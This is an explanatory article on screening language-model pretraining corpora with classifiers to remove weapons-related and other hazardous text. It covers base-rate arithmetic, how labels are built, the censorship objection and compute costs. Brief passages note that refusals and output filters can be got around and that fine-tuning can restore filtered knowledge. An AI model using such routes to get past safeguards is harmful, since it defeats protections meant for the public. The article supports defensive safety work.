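# Screening pretraining corpora with classifiers: what it costs and what it misses

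## What corpus screening is and why rare targets are hard to remove

Corpus screening means running an automatic filter over every document in the text used to train a language model and removing the ones it flags. Developers use it to keep particular material out of a model, such as biology useful for making weapons, illegal content or personal information. The documents a developer wants to remove, called targets, usually make up a tiny share of the corpus, and this causes most of the difficulty. Nearly all the other documents are harmless, so a filter with a low error rate can still wrongly flag a great many of them when it screens hundreds of millions of documents.

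### The text a model learns from

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, developers have the model predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, the pretraining corpus, and adjust it whenever its prediction is off. This stage takes weeks or months, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A shorter stage, post-training, then refines the model for use. Developers screen the corpus before both stages, while they collect and clean the data and remove duplicates.

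A corpus is made up of documents, each a single web page, scientific paper or code file. Most documents come from web crawls, in which a program follows links and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit that makes such crawls public, counted 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 archive. Nobody can read that many pages, and the pages keep changing. About a third of those in the August archive came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

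Developers measure the size of a corpus in tokens, the words and word fragments into which a program called a tokenizer cuts the text. The count depends on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on about 12.5 trillion tokens and estimates that other tokenizers would have produced more than 15 trillion from the same text. The borders between documents largely stop mattering during training. *OPEN-1B* (2026), for example, describes joining documents end to end with a marker between them, then slicing the stream into windows of 4,096 tokens. Any decision to drop a whole document therefore has to be made before training.

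Many developers finish pretraining with a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more that included extra scientific and instructional material. They call this second phase annealing, while others call it midtraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) had 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 100 billion of midtraining data. The data for both phases needs screening. One filter that O'Brien and colleagues built removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents, as one would expect when the annealing data holds more biology.

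### Why remove material before training

A developer could instead leave the material in and add safeguards later. Post-training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a separate classifier can check users' inputs and the model's outputs. Neither changes the knowledge stored in the model, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out, so a determined user may still get around them. Open-weight models are even more vulnerable because anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model without the separate classifier, and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on any text.

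Unlearning techniques try to erase knowledge from the finished model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, review this work and conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it, because current methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, note that erasing harmful knowledge can also damage other abilities.

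Filtering before training seems to give longer-lasting protection. O'Brien and colleagues screened their corpus for biology related to weapons, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, and then tried to teach the missing knowledge back. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical text, and its filtered model of about one billion parameters needed only some 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to exam-style questions, while *DETER* measured next-token prediction, and a model may well learn a field's vocabulary long before it can answer questions about it. Still, the protection from screening probably varies a lot with the subject and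 the test.

Screening has other drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model that never learned something can still use it when a user pastes in a document that explains it. Filtering also produces a single model with fixed abilities, so a developer who wants a second version for a vetted virology laboratory has to train it separately. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. Developers still use it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of the corpus for sexual content and personal information, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later.

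### Scores and thresholds

The usual filter is a classifier, a program that scores each document, often between 0 and 1. Documents that look more like targets get higher scores. The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it.

A score of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean an even chance that the document is a target, and a sensible threshold can be far from 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105 for one of their filters. Raising the threshold to 0.5 reduced the share of annealing documents it removed, from 4.96% to 2.02%.

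In practice, the scores of targets and harmless documents overlap, so no threshold removes every target and keeps every harmless document. A paper on vaccine design shares most of its words with a paper on making a virus more dangerous, and a target written as a chatty forum post may score below both. Lowering the threshold removes more targets but also more harmless text.

How many target documents a filter misses, and how many other documents it removes, depends on the threshold as well as the classifier. Glarou and Jaggi's medical classifier has a reported AUROC of 0.98, which means it scores a random medical document above a random non-medical one about 98% of the time. Yet at the threshold that maximised F1, a common measure that balances the two kinds of error, it would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. For their filter, Glarou and Jaggi chose a looser threshold that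 caught 99% of medical documents but removed 20% of all tokens, and fewer than half of the removed documents were medical. For another purpose they used a strict threshold, at which 94% of the selected documents were medical but 49% of medical documents were missed.

### Four outcomes and six rates

Every screening decision ends in one of four ways. The document is a target or it isn't, and the filter flags it or keeps it. (Deciding which documents really are targets takes a labeller, an expert or a large model whose judgment counts as the correct answer.)

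The example corpus is an invented set of 400 million documents and 500 billion tokens. It is close in size to the web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used, which had 409,935,485 documents. In the example corpus, 40,000 documents, or 1 in 10,000, are targets. The example filter flags 98% of targets and 1% of harmless documents.

| | Filter flags the document | Filter keeps the document |
|---|---|---|
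| Target | 39,200 (true positives) | 800 (false negatives, or misses) |
| Harmless | 3,999,600 (false positives) | 395,960,400 (true negatives) |

Six rates describe the result:

- **Prevalence**, written π, is the share of all documents that are targets. Here it is 0.01%. Statisticians also call it the base rate.
- **Recall**, R, is the share of targets that the filter flags: 98%.
- The **false positive rate**, F, is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags: 1%.
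- The **flag rate** is the share of all documents that the filter flags: 4,038,800 out of 400 million, or 1.01%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged documents that are targets: 39,200 out of 4,038,800, or 0.97%.
- The **residual rate** is the share of the retained pile, meaning the documents left after screening, that is still targets: 800 out of 395,961,200, or about 1 in 495,000.

A seemingly excellent filter still deletes about 102 harmless documents for every target it catches, and 800 targets remain in the training data.

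The first three rates determine the others. Of all documents, a share πR are targets that the filter flags, and a share (1−π)F are harmless documents that it flags. Their sum is the flag rate, and precision is the target part of that sum:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The retained pile works the same way, with the shares that the filter fails to flag:

$$\text{residual rate} = \frac{\pi(1-R)}{\pi(1-R) + (1-\pi)(1-F)}$$

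### What rarity does to the arithmetic

When π is very small, 1−π is close to 1, so the ratio of targets to harmless documents among the deletions is about πR/F. Raising recall from 98% to its maximum of 100% increases precision in the example corpus only from 0.97% to 0.99%. Lowering the false positive rate can increase precision much more, because F can fall by a factor of ten, and then by ten again. The table below holds recall at 98% and changes only F.

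| False positive rate | Harmless documents removed | Precision | Accuracy | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,999,600 | 0.97% | 99.00% | 1 in 495,000 |
| 0.1% | 399,960 | 8.9% | 99.90% | 1 in 499,000 |
| 0.01% | 39,996 | 49.5% | 99.9898% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.001% | about 4,000 | 90.7% | 99.9988% | 1 in 500,000 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | none | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |

As a rule of thumb, for half of a filter's deletions to be correct, its false positive rate has to be about as low as the prevalence of targets. If 1 document in 10,000 is a target, the filter can wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless documents.

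The last column hardly changes because, for rare targets, the residual rate is close to π(1−R), which does not depend on F. Improving precision a hundredfold at the same recall saves a lot of good text but leaves the retained text about as contaminated as before.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless here. A filter that flags nothing correctly classifies 399,960,000 of 400 million documents, or 99.99%. Its only errors are the 40,000 targets it misses, while the filter with a false positive rate of 0.01% makes 40,796 errors, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would leave every target in.

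Precision measured on a test set is misleading in a similar way, because test sets contain a much higher proportion of targets than real corpora do. The filter with 98% recall and a 1% false positive rate has 99% precision on a test set that is half targets. Glarou and Jaggi's figures imply that roughly 9% of their corpus is medical and that their strict cut wrongly flags about a third of 1% of the rest. If a filter with the same error rates were applied to the example corpus, where targets are much rarer, its precision would fall from 94% to about 1.5%, and it would delete about 1.3 million harmless documents to catch 20,400 targets.

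The false positive rate depends on which harmless documents someone tests, so correcting for prevalence isn't enough to predict precision on a real corpus. O'Brien and colleagues tried a list of forbidden keywords on a test set in which 36% of documents were targets, and measured 98% recall and 44% precision, which means the list flagged roughly 69% of the harmless test documents. On the pretraining corpus, it flagged only 8.42% of all documents. The harmless part of the test set contained a lot of general biology, plus web pages that the keyword list had already picked out, while a web crawl is mostly about other things. A developer who put the 69% into the formula for precision would have overestimated the flag rate by a factor of eight.

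### Three costs

Screening has three costs, and a gain on one often means a loss on another.

One difficulty is the amount of computation required. The filter has to process every document, including the 99.99% that are harmless, so even a little computation per document adds up. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers and found that the one with the best test scores, which used a large language model, required too much computation to run over their whole corpus. They scanned it with a much smaller model instead.

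Screening also removes harmless text. At an average of 1,250 tokens per document, the 4 million wrongly flagged documents in the example corpus hold about 5 billion tokens, or 1% of the total. That loss is probably tolerable for the corpus as a whole, but false positives cluster around the target. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used contains common medical research terms such as "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells". If the example corpus held 10 million biology documents and all the false positives were among them, the model would lose 40% of its biology documents even with a flag rate of 1%. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern in their trained models, where the main damage from overly aggressive filtering was in chemistry and biology.

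The classifier also misses 800 target documents, which at average length come to about a million tokens, or 1 in 500,000 of the corpus. Whether that matters depends on whether they are, for example, 800 copies of one encyclopedia paragraph or 800 separate laboratory protocols. The missed documents are also unlikely to be representative of the targets, since a classifier tends to miss documents that differ from its training examples.

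Moving the classifier's threshold to lose less harmless text makes it miss more targets, and vice versa. A classifier that uses more compute can reduce both errors, as long as it is more accurate on the documents in the corpus.

### Inspecting everything with an imperfect inspector

Corpus screening uses a classifier to check every document and remove those that fail, much as a factory inspector checks every part and throws out the defective ones. If the classifier sometimes errs, it will remove some good documents and keep some bad ones.

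After a screening run, the developer knows how many documents the filter flagged and how many it kept. In the example corpus, those totals are 4,038,800 and 395,961,200. The developer doesn't know how many documents in each group are targets, because a missed target has a low score like everything else the filter kept. The flag rate doesn't settle this either, since filters with very different recall can flag the same share of documents.

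To find out which targets the filter missed, a labeller has to check a sample of the retained documents after filtering. Rare targets are hard to find this way too. If 1 in 495,000 retained documents is a target, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 2% chance of containing at least one.

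## Defining the target and building a labelled test set

"Dangerous biology" is too vague to define a filter's target. A developer needs a rule that two people could apply to the same web page and usually get the same answer. A broader rule also raises precision, even if the filter's recall and false positive rate stay the same. Suppose the developer of the example corpus widens the rule to include more virology, so that 400,000 documents count as targets instead of 40,000. With 98% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the filter's precision rises from 0.97% to 8.9%, but the number of targets it misses also rises from 800 to 8,000.

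### From an aim to a rule

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), turned the aim into 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Writing the questions cost over $200,000. Experts started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would go through. In biology these steps are choosing, designing, building and testing an agent, then learning from the results. For most steps they listed knowledge that would help, such as how to reconstruct viruses or measure their properties.

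Li and colleagues also sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. General biology, such as what mitochondria do, is at the bottom, and a recipe for smallpox is at the top. The questions cover only the middle level, such as expert virology, because a public test of the top level would spread dangerous information. The team looked for facts that are precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous ones, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. A model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores well may still be unable to put the facts together.

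A rule for labelling documents also has to cover cases that an exam can leave out. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, listed symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology as targets, and excluded psychiatry, epidemiology, healthcare policy and pregnancy. A page about strokes is therefore a target, but a page about schizophrenia isn't. This division would look odd to a doctor, but it mostly follows the topics of the medical exams they gave their finished models. O'Brien and colleagues took the knowledge tested by WMDP's biology questions as their target. They acknowledge that a real deployment needs carefully drawn boundaries, and that drawing them usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit.

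Whoever writes the rule should try it on examples. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning methods, describes how its team had a model based on GPT-5 pick out concepts with both harmless and harmful uses. The team analysed the results in batches of 100 and revised the instructions as they went. They added sample answers, and told the model to leave out concepts where even asking for information may point to a harmful aim. Two graduate students then checked about 1,000 of the labels independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

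$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. The correction matters when targets are rare, because two people who each label a random 1% of pages as targets will agree on about 98% of pages.

### Topic and capability

A classifier trained on these labels learns to recognise text about a subject, but the developer wants to find text that makes a model more capable of harm. A page can be about the subject without teaching a model anything useful, and a model can learn a lot from pages about something else. Rathi and Radford therefore call their labels a proxy, and give the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which learned basic French from English pages containing occasional French phrases. A filter that removed documents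 written in French would have kept those pages.

WMDP has a similar gap. Researchers often treat its "forget" collections, sets of documents on the hazardous topics, as the source of the knowledge that the questions test. *SHRED* (2026) checked this assumption by searching the collections for any word of seven or more characters from each correct answer. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the biology matches were coincidental. Word matching is a crude test, since it also misses paraphrases. Still, a model can probably learn the answers to many of these questions from text that looks unlike the labelled documents, and a filter trained on those documents may well leave that text in.

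A developer could instead label documents by their effect on the model. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training document contributed to a given behaviour, and *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should use them to find better rules for choosing data. The paper's main example is a study by Coalson and colleagues, who ranked the training documents of a small model by estimated influence on toxic output. Deleting the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text. Each document's score had combined the influence of toxic passages, stray words in harmless text and common function words. When the researchers separated these and penalised only about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

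Factual knowledge may be easier to trace to particular documents than toxicity, which is a matter of style. For now, developers mostly label documents by topic. Rathi and Radford think their trained models show that this proxy works well at scale. Glarou and Jaggi are more cautious, and note that a model can still learn a target subject from the text that even a sophisticated filter leaves in.

### The censorship objection

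This procedure can target harmless material as well as dangerous material. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that methods for withholding bomb-making instructions can also withhold historical facts or political opinions. They call this misuse when it violates recognised human rights, such as access to information, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users. Screening is an especially strong form of control because a model cannot provide facts it never learned unless later training or the user supplies them.

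Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies already remove "problematic" information from their data and compile lists of sensitive keywords. The effects can also spread to other developers. Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text in that script.

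One reply to the objection, which Ball and Hackemann grant, is that only well-resourced actors can retrain a model from scratch on altered data. Pretraining takes a lot of computation, expertise and access to the whole training pipeline, whereas anyone who runs a chatbot can change its hidden instructions in moments. These requirements rule out most small-scale misusers, but the reply is a weak answer to the objection as a whole because Ball and Hackemann worry about governments and large AI companies, which have these resources or can compel others to use them.

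Censors can also ban foreign models outright, and they can use keyword lists without any help from safety research. Better classifiers may still help censors by picking out viewpoints as well as words. Publishing the labelling rule would at least let outsiders judge what a developer is removing. O'Brien and colleagues found that frontier developers who mentioned filtering gave no precise details of what they had filtered or how. The researchers released their own code and models but withheld their dataset of filtered text as a precaution. Publishing all the removed documents would help answer the censorship objection, but it would also give readers a collection of material that the developer considers dangerous.

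### Where labels come from

To train and test a filter, a developer needs thousands of labelled documents. Labelling random pages is impractical when targets are rare. In the example corpus, a labeller would have to read about 10 million pages to find 1,000 targets. Developers therefore get most of their labelled targets in other ways.

Experts can choose the documents for a labelled test set. The WMDP-Bio collections contain 24,453 papers with the kind of knowledge that the WMDP-Bio questions test and 66,360 papers on general biology, all from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. O'Brien and colleagues used these as their most trusted labels. Li and colleagues had used keywords to keep biosecurity topics out of the general collection, so it probably has few of the harmless papers that are hardest to tell from targets. The larger problem is that almost all the documents are scientific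 papers, and the same knowledge could appear on the web as a lecture, a news article or an exam.

O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this partly by having a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite papers in those three formats. They made three copies of every target paper and kept each paper's copies on the same side of the train-test split, so that a classifier was never trained on one version and tested on another. Rewriting changes the format, but the facts are still the ones that researchers chose to publish.

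A large model can also label real web pages. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 pages that their keyword list had flagged. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label documents from research archives and an educational web corpus. These labels cover the messy text that a filter will process in practice. However, a high test score then means only that the filter agrees with the large model, including where the large model is wrong.

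Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they made synthetic ones. For harmful examples, they asked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusal training to answer WMDP questions. For harmless examples, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. This method is quick and produces as many documents as the developer wants, but every document is a model's answer to an exam question.

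Rathi and Radford also needed labels for single tokens, which would take people far too long to write. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. The steps were:

1. One Claude model wrote a description of each feature, and another decided whether the description was medical. After discarding features with poor descriptions, Rathi and Radford had 600 medical ones.
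2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at four standard deviations above their average.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. In this way the whole phrase "insert the catheter" can count as medical, and not only the last word.

Running this labelling method over an entire corpus would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used it to label a sample and trained a small classifier on that sample. They also tried giving every token the label of its sentence or document. Token classifiers trained on these coarser labels were only slightly worse. Poor labels did more harm to classifiers for whole documents. When a weak document classifier labelled the training data for a stronger one, the stronger one performed worse than the weak one.

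### Anthropic's comparison of six classifiers

Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, used their synthetic documents to compare ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six methods:

- A small language model fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with a "constitution", a written account of what counts as harmful. They also tried a second constitution with a different focus.
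- A model fine-tuned on harmful documents. If it predicts a document much better than the original model does, the document is probably harmful.
- The same comparison, but with harmful documents placed in the model's prompt instead of fine-tuning.
- fastText, a very cheap classifier that works from words and pairs of words and ignores the order of the rest.
- A list of names connected with such weapons. The more densely they occur in a document, the higher its score.

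They scored all of these except the name list, which they had designed to catch only some kinds of harm. Their measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

Like precision, F1 depends on the share of targets in the test set. The example filter, with 98% recall and a 1% false positive rate, has an F1 of 0.985 on a test set that is half targets, but only 0.019 on the example corpus. Scores of 0.96 and 0.94 on a synthetic test set are therefore weak evidence of either classifier's precision on a corpus where targets are rare.

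Even the ranking by test score was unreliable. Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the small model, which took far less compute to run, and tried adding the prompted one as a second step. Based on the test scores, the second step should have improved the filter. Yet models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on WMDP questions than models trained with no filtering at all, although filtering was meant to lower their scores. Chen and colleagues dropped the second step and used the small model alone.

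They suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones for the test scores to carry over. They also think that the definition of harm may be too subtle to put in a prompt, while a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has much direct evidence. The synthetic test may also have been too easy. A classifier could do well by telling specialist questions from ordinary exam questions, which is little help in classifying a badly written forum post. Chen and colleagues read samples of the real documents that their classifiers flagged, and found the kind of material they wanted to remove. This is some evidence of good precision, but it doesn't show what the classifiers missed.

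### Why test scores don't carry over to a corpus

A test set can differ greatly from the real corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flagged about 13,500 of the 19,521 harmless test documents (69%), but only 8.42% of all documents in the real corpus.

O'Brien and colleagues also reported scores for the test set without the web pages, so readers can calculate the rates for each part.

| Part of the test set | Targets | Harmless documents | Recall | False positive rate |
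|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, related texts and rewritten copies | 9,782 | 12,884 | 98% | 53% |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 1,027 | 6,637 | 100% | 100% |
| Whole test set | 10,809 | 19,521 | 98% | 69% |

The web pages score 100% on both rates because O'Brien and colleagues took them only from pages the keyword list had already flagged. These pages make sense as training data for the second classifier in the filter chain, which only has to judge flagged pages, but they can't be used to measure how often the list is right or wrong on the web. Most of the other harmless documents were biology papers or rewritten copies of papers, which share far more vocabulary with the targets than ordinary web pages do.

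The same labels allow a rough estimate of the list's precision on the corpus. Llama labelled 8,538 of the 74,865 flagged web pages in the training, validation and test sets as targets. If those pages were a random sample of all flagged pages, the list's precision on the corpus was about 11%, compared with 44% on the test set, and its false positive rate was about 7.5%.

Recall is harder to correct. The keyword list had already caught every web target in the test set. The other targets are papers from the collection that supplied the keywords, and rewritten copies of those papers. The test therefore can't show whether the filter removes most targets in the corpus, although O'Brien and colleagues take the 98% as a sign that it is probably removing the vast majority. The list left about 375 million web documents unflagged. If 1 in 1,000 of them were a target by Llama's standard, the list's recall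 on the corpus would be about 91%, and if 1 in 100 were, it would be about 51%. The test score would be 98% in both cases. The low WMDP scores of the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data are better evidence that the filter worked.

When targets are very rare, the false positive rate on the real corpus is close to the flag rate, so a developer can estimate it with almost no extra work. Labelling a random sample of flagged documents then gives the precision. Estimating recall also requires labelling a sample of the retained documents and correcting for the labeller's mistakes.

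Taking the test pages from the corpus itself also helps. Rathi and Radford tested their document classifier only on pages from the web corpus they meant to screen, and it scored an F1 of 0.94. The classifier marked 18% of that corpus's documents as medical, so even a small random sample contains many targets. A random sample is much less useful when targets are as rare as in the example corpus.

A filter's mistakes can also go unnoticed if the developer uses the same filter to evaluate the trained model. Glarou and Jaggi used their document classifier to sort some of their held-out text into medical and general. A medical page that the classifier misses stays in the training data, and a similar page in the held-out text counts as general, so this measure can't reveal the error. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their models on PubMed papers and medical exams, which don't depend on the classifier.

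### Formats and languages missing from the labels

A test set measures recall only on the kinds of document someone thought to label. O'Brien and colleagues used papers, lectures, news-style articles, exams and the web pages their keywords caught. A forum thread that describes a technique in slang, or a product list with no explanation, could be missing from all of these. Over two thirds of the targets in their test set were rewritten copies, and fewer than a tenth were real web pages.

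Their corpus was in English, so they didn't need labels in other languages. A developer who used the same keyword list on a multilingual crawl would get few matches in Russian or Chinese apart from Latin names and abbreviations. If 10% of the targets in the example corpus were in languages missing from the labels, and the filter caught 20% of those and 98% of the rest, overall recall would be 90%. The filter would leave 3,920 targets in the corpus instead of 800, but recall measured on an English-only test set would still be 98%.

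## What each kind of classifier costs to run over a corpus

Screening the example corpus could cost from about a hundred euros to millions of dollars, depending on the classifier. A keyword search needs very little computation per word, while a model with 70 billion parameters does about 140 billion calculations for every token it processes. Developers therefore rarely run their most capable classifier over a whole corpus.

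### How each kind of classifier reads a document

String matching is the cheapest method. A program searches the text for any entry on a list, such as the names of pathogens, and a good algorithm can look for thousands of entries in a single pass. Regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters, can also find things like equations. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) built a training corpus limited to US elementary school material. They removed any document in which a regular expression matched a square root, an integral sign or other advanced notation. They also removed texts in which people usually learn more than 5% of the words after the age of 12. Rules like these run quickly on ordinary processors and are easy to inspect, but they ignore context.

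Bag-of-words models learn from labelled examples which words matter. The usual choice is fastText, which stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and each short run of words. To score a document, it averages the vectors and applies a simple formula to the average. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained one on 600,000 samples, with 256 numbers per vector and runs of up to three words. Such a model can read documents of any length without a GPU, but a dangerous paragraph in a long, otherwise harmless document barely changes the average.

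Small encoder models, with roughly 100 million to 600 million parameters, represent each token using the words on both sides of it. This context matters because, as Rathi and Radford point out, only context shows whether "virus" belongs to virology or to computer security. Encoders can process only a limited amount of text at once, often 512 tokens in older models and 8,192 in the newer ModernBERT. A developer has to split longer documents or ignore the text past the limit.

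Many developers leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small scoring layer on top. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) did this in *The FineWeb Datasets*, using 410,000 web pages that Llama 3 70B had scored for educational value. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried training the encoder as well in *CCI3.0-HQ* and gained very little. If the encoder is left unchanged, a developer who stores its output for every document can later train a new scoring layer for a different target without running the encoder over the corpus again.

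A language model of about half a billion parameters can write out several labels at once. Essential AI used one to label 23.6 billion web documents for *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025). It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on labels from Qwen2.5-32B, a model 64 times larger, to sort documents into 12 sets of categories, such as subject and type of page. On a random sample, the small model's average agreement with two reference models, measured by kappa, was 0.71, compared with 0.74 for the large one.

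A prompted large model needs no training, because the developer puts the labelling rule in the prompt. The model reads the rule and the document, then writes an answer, often with its reasoning. In Essential AI's tests the rule took up 2,104 tokens, the average document about 930 and the average answer 791. Long answers are expensive because a model can read a whole document in parallel but has to write one token at a time. Essential AI measured how many documents each setup could process:

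| Model | What it reads and writes | Documents per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Full instructions, long answer | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Full instructions, long answer | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No instructions, short answer | 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Full instructions, long answer | 5.07 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | No instructions, short answer | 70.28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | No instructions, scoring layer only | 189.23 |

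With long answers, replacing the 32B model with the 0.5B one made labelling only 3.6 times faster. Cutting the answers to 51 tokens then made it another ten times faster. The 32B model with short answers processed more documents than the 0.5B model with long ones. A screening filter usually needs only one score per document, so the last row is the relevant one for a small model.

### Cost as a share of training

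Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4 more. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of test questions that leak into training data, uses the same rule to budget its experiments. Training a model of 410 million parameters on 200 million tokens takes 6 × 410 million × 200 million, or about 5 × 10¹⁷, operations.

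Let $P_c$ be the number of parameters in the classifier, $P_m$ the number in the model to be trained, and $D$ the number of tokens it trains on. If the classifier reads $k$ tokens for every token of training, then

$$\frac{\text{screening}}{\text{training}} = \frac{2P_c \times kD}{6P_m \times D} = \frac{kP_c}{3P_m}$$

The size of the corpus cancels out. With $k$ equal to 1, the formula gives these shares:

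| Classifier | Model to be trained | Screening as a share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.9% |
| 0.4 billion | 100 billion | 0.13% |
| 70 billion | 6.9 billion | 338% |
| 70 billion | 100 billion | 23% |

Almost anyone with enough compute to train the model can therefore also run a small encoder over its corpus. Running a 70-billion-parameter labeller, however, takes more than three times as much compute as training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, even before the labeller writes any answers.

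The formula also gives the largest classifier that fits a compute budget. If screening can use at most 1% of training compute, a developer training a 100-billion-parameter model can run a classifier with up to 3 billion parameters over the whole corpus. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the limit is about 0.2 billion. O'Brien and colleagues stayed under 1% by running their encoder only on documents that the keyword list had flagged.

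In practice $k$ often differs from 1. It is lower if the model trains on the same text several times or the classifier reads only part of each document, and higher if the developer throws away most of what the classifier reads. Li and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on about 80 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens, so $k$ would be about 16 for a classifier that read the whole dataset. A 0.4-billion-parameter encoder would have used 43% as much compute as the training run, compared with 2.7% if $k$ were 1.

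Developers pay for GPU time, though, and small classifiers tend to use GPUs less efficiently than training does. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports about 415 trillion operations per second on each GPU while training a 3-billion-parameter model. Essential AI's speeds for its 0.5-billion-parameter model imply about 177 trillion with a scoring layer and 69 trillion when the model wrote short answers. On these figures, screening's share of GPU time is roughly two to six times its share of operations. For the 0.4-billion-parameter encoder and the 6.9-billion-parameter model, screening's share would be about 4% to 12% of GPU time, compared with 2% of operations.

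This correction is rough because the two projects used different GPUs and training runs vary in efficiency. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reached 39–42% of the hardware's theoretical maximum, while *EngGPT2* (2026) averaged about 21%. A less efficient training run makes the compute used for screening look smaller by comparison.

### Reported costs

Most published costs come from quality filters, which pick out educational or well-written text. These figures also help estimate the cost of screening for dangerous text, because a classifier does the same calculations whether it scores educational value or danger. The running cost depends on the classifier's size, how much it reads and how much it writes. However, a quality filter's accuracy is weak evidence of how well a similar classifier would find weapons-related biology.

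The last two columns below scale each cost to the example corpus, by tokens where possible and otherwise by documents. They use €2 per GPU-hour, which *EngGPT2* assumed for a run mostly on A100 GPUs, and an assumed €0.05 per CPU-hour. Newer GPUs may cost more per hour.

| Dataset and source | Classifier | Text and reported cost | Scaled to the example corpus | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-FineWeb, Wang and colleagues, 2025 | fastText | 15 trillion tokens; 80 CPUs for 1,000 hours | 2,700 CPU-hours | €130 |
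| FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues, 2024 | Small encoder | 15 trillion tokens; 6,000 H100 GPU-hours | 200 GPU-hours | €400 |
| Essential-Web, Essential AI, 2025 | 0.5B language model | 24 trillion tokens; about 90,000 MI300X GPU-hours | 1,900 GPU-hours | €3,800 |
| CCI3.0-HQ, Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 0.5B encoder | 1.5 billion samples; 9,700 A100 GPU-hours | 2,600 GPU-hours | €5,200 |
| FineWeb-Edu, Li and colleagues, 2026 | Prompted Gemini 3 Flash | 6.95 billion samples; $46 million (estimate) | Depends on how long a sample is | $0.6–18 million |

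For comparison, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports 6,300 GPU-hours for training a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, the same size as the example corpus. That is about €12,600 at the same price per GPU-hour. Running any of these classifiers except the last would cost less than half as much as training even this small model.

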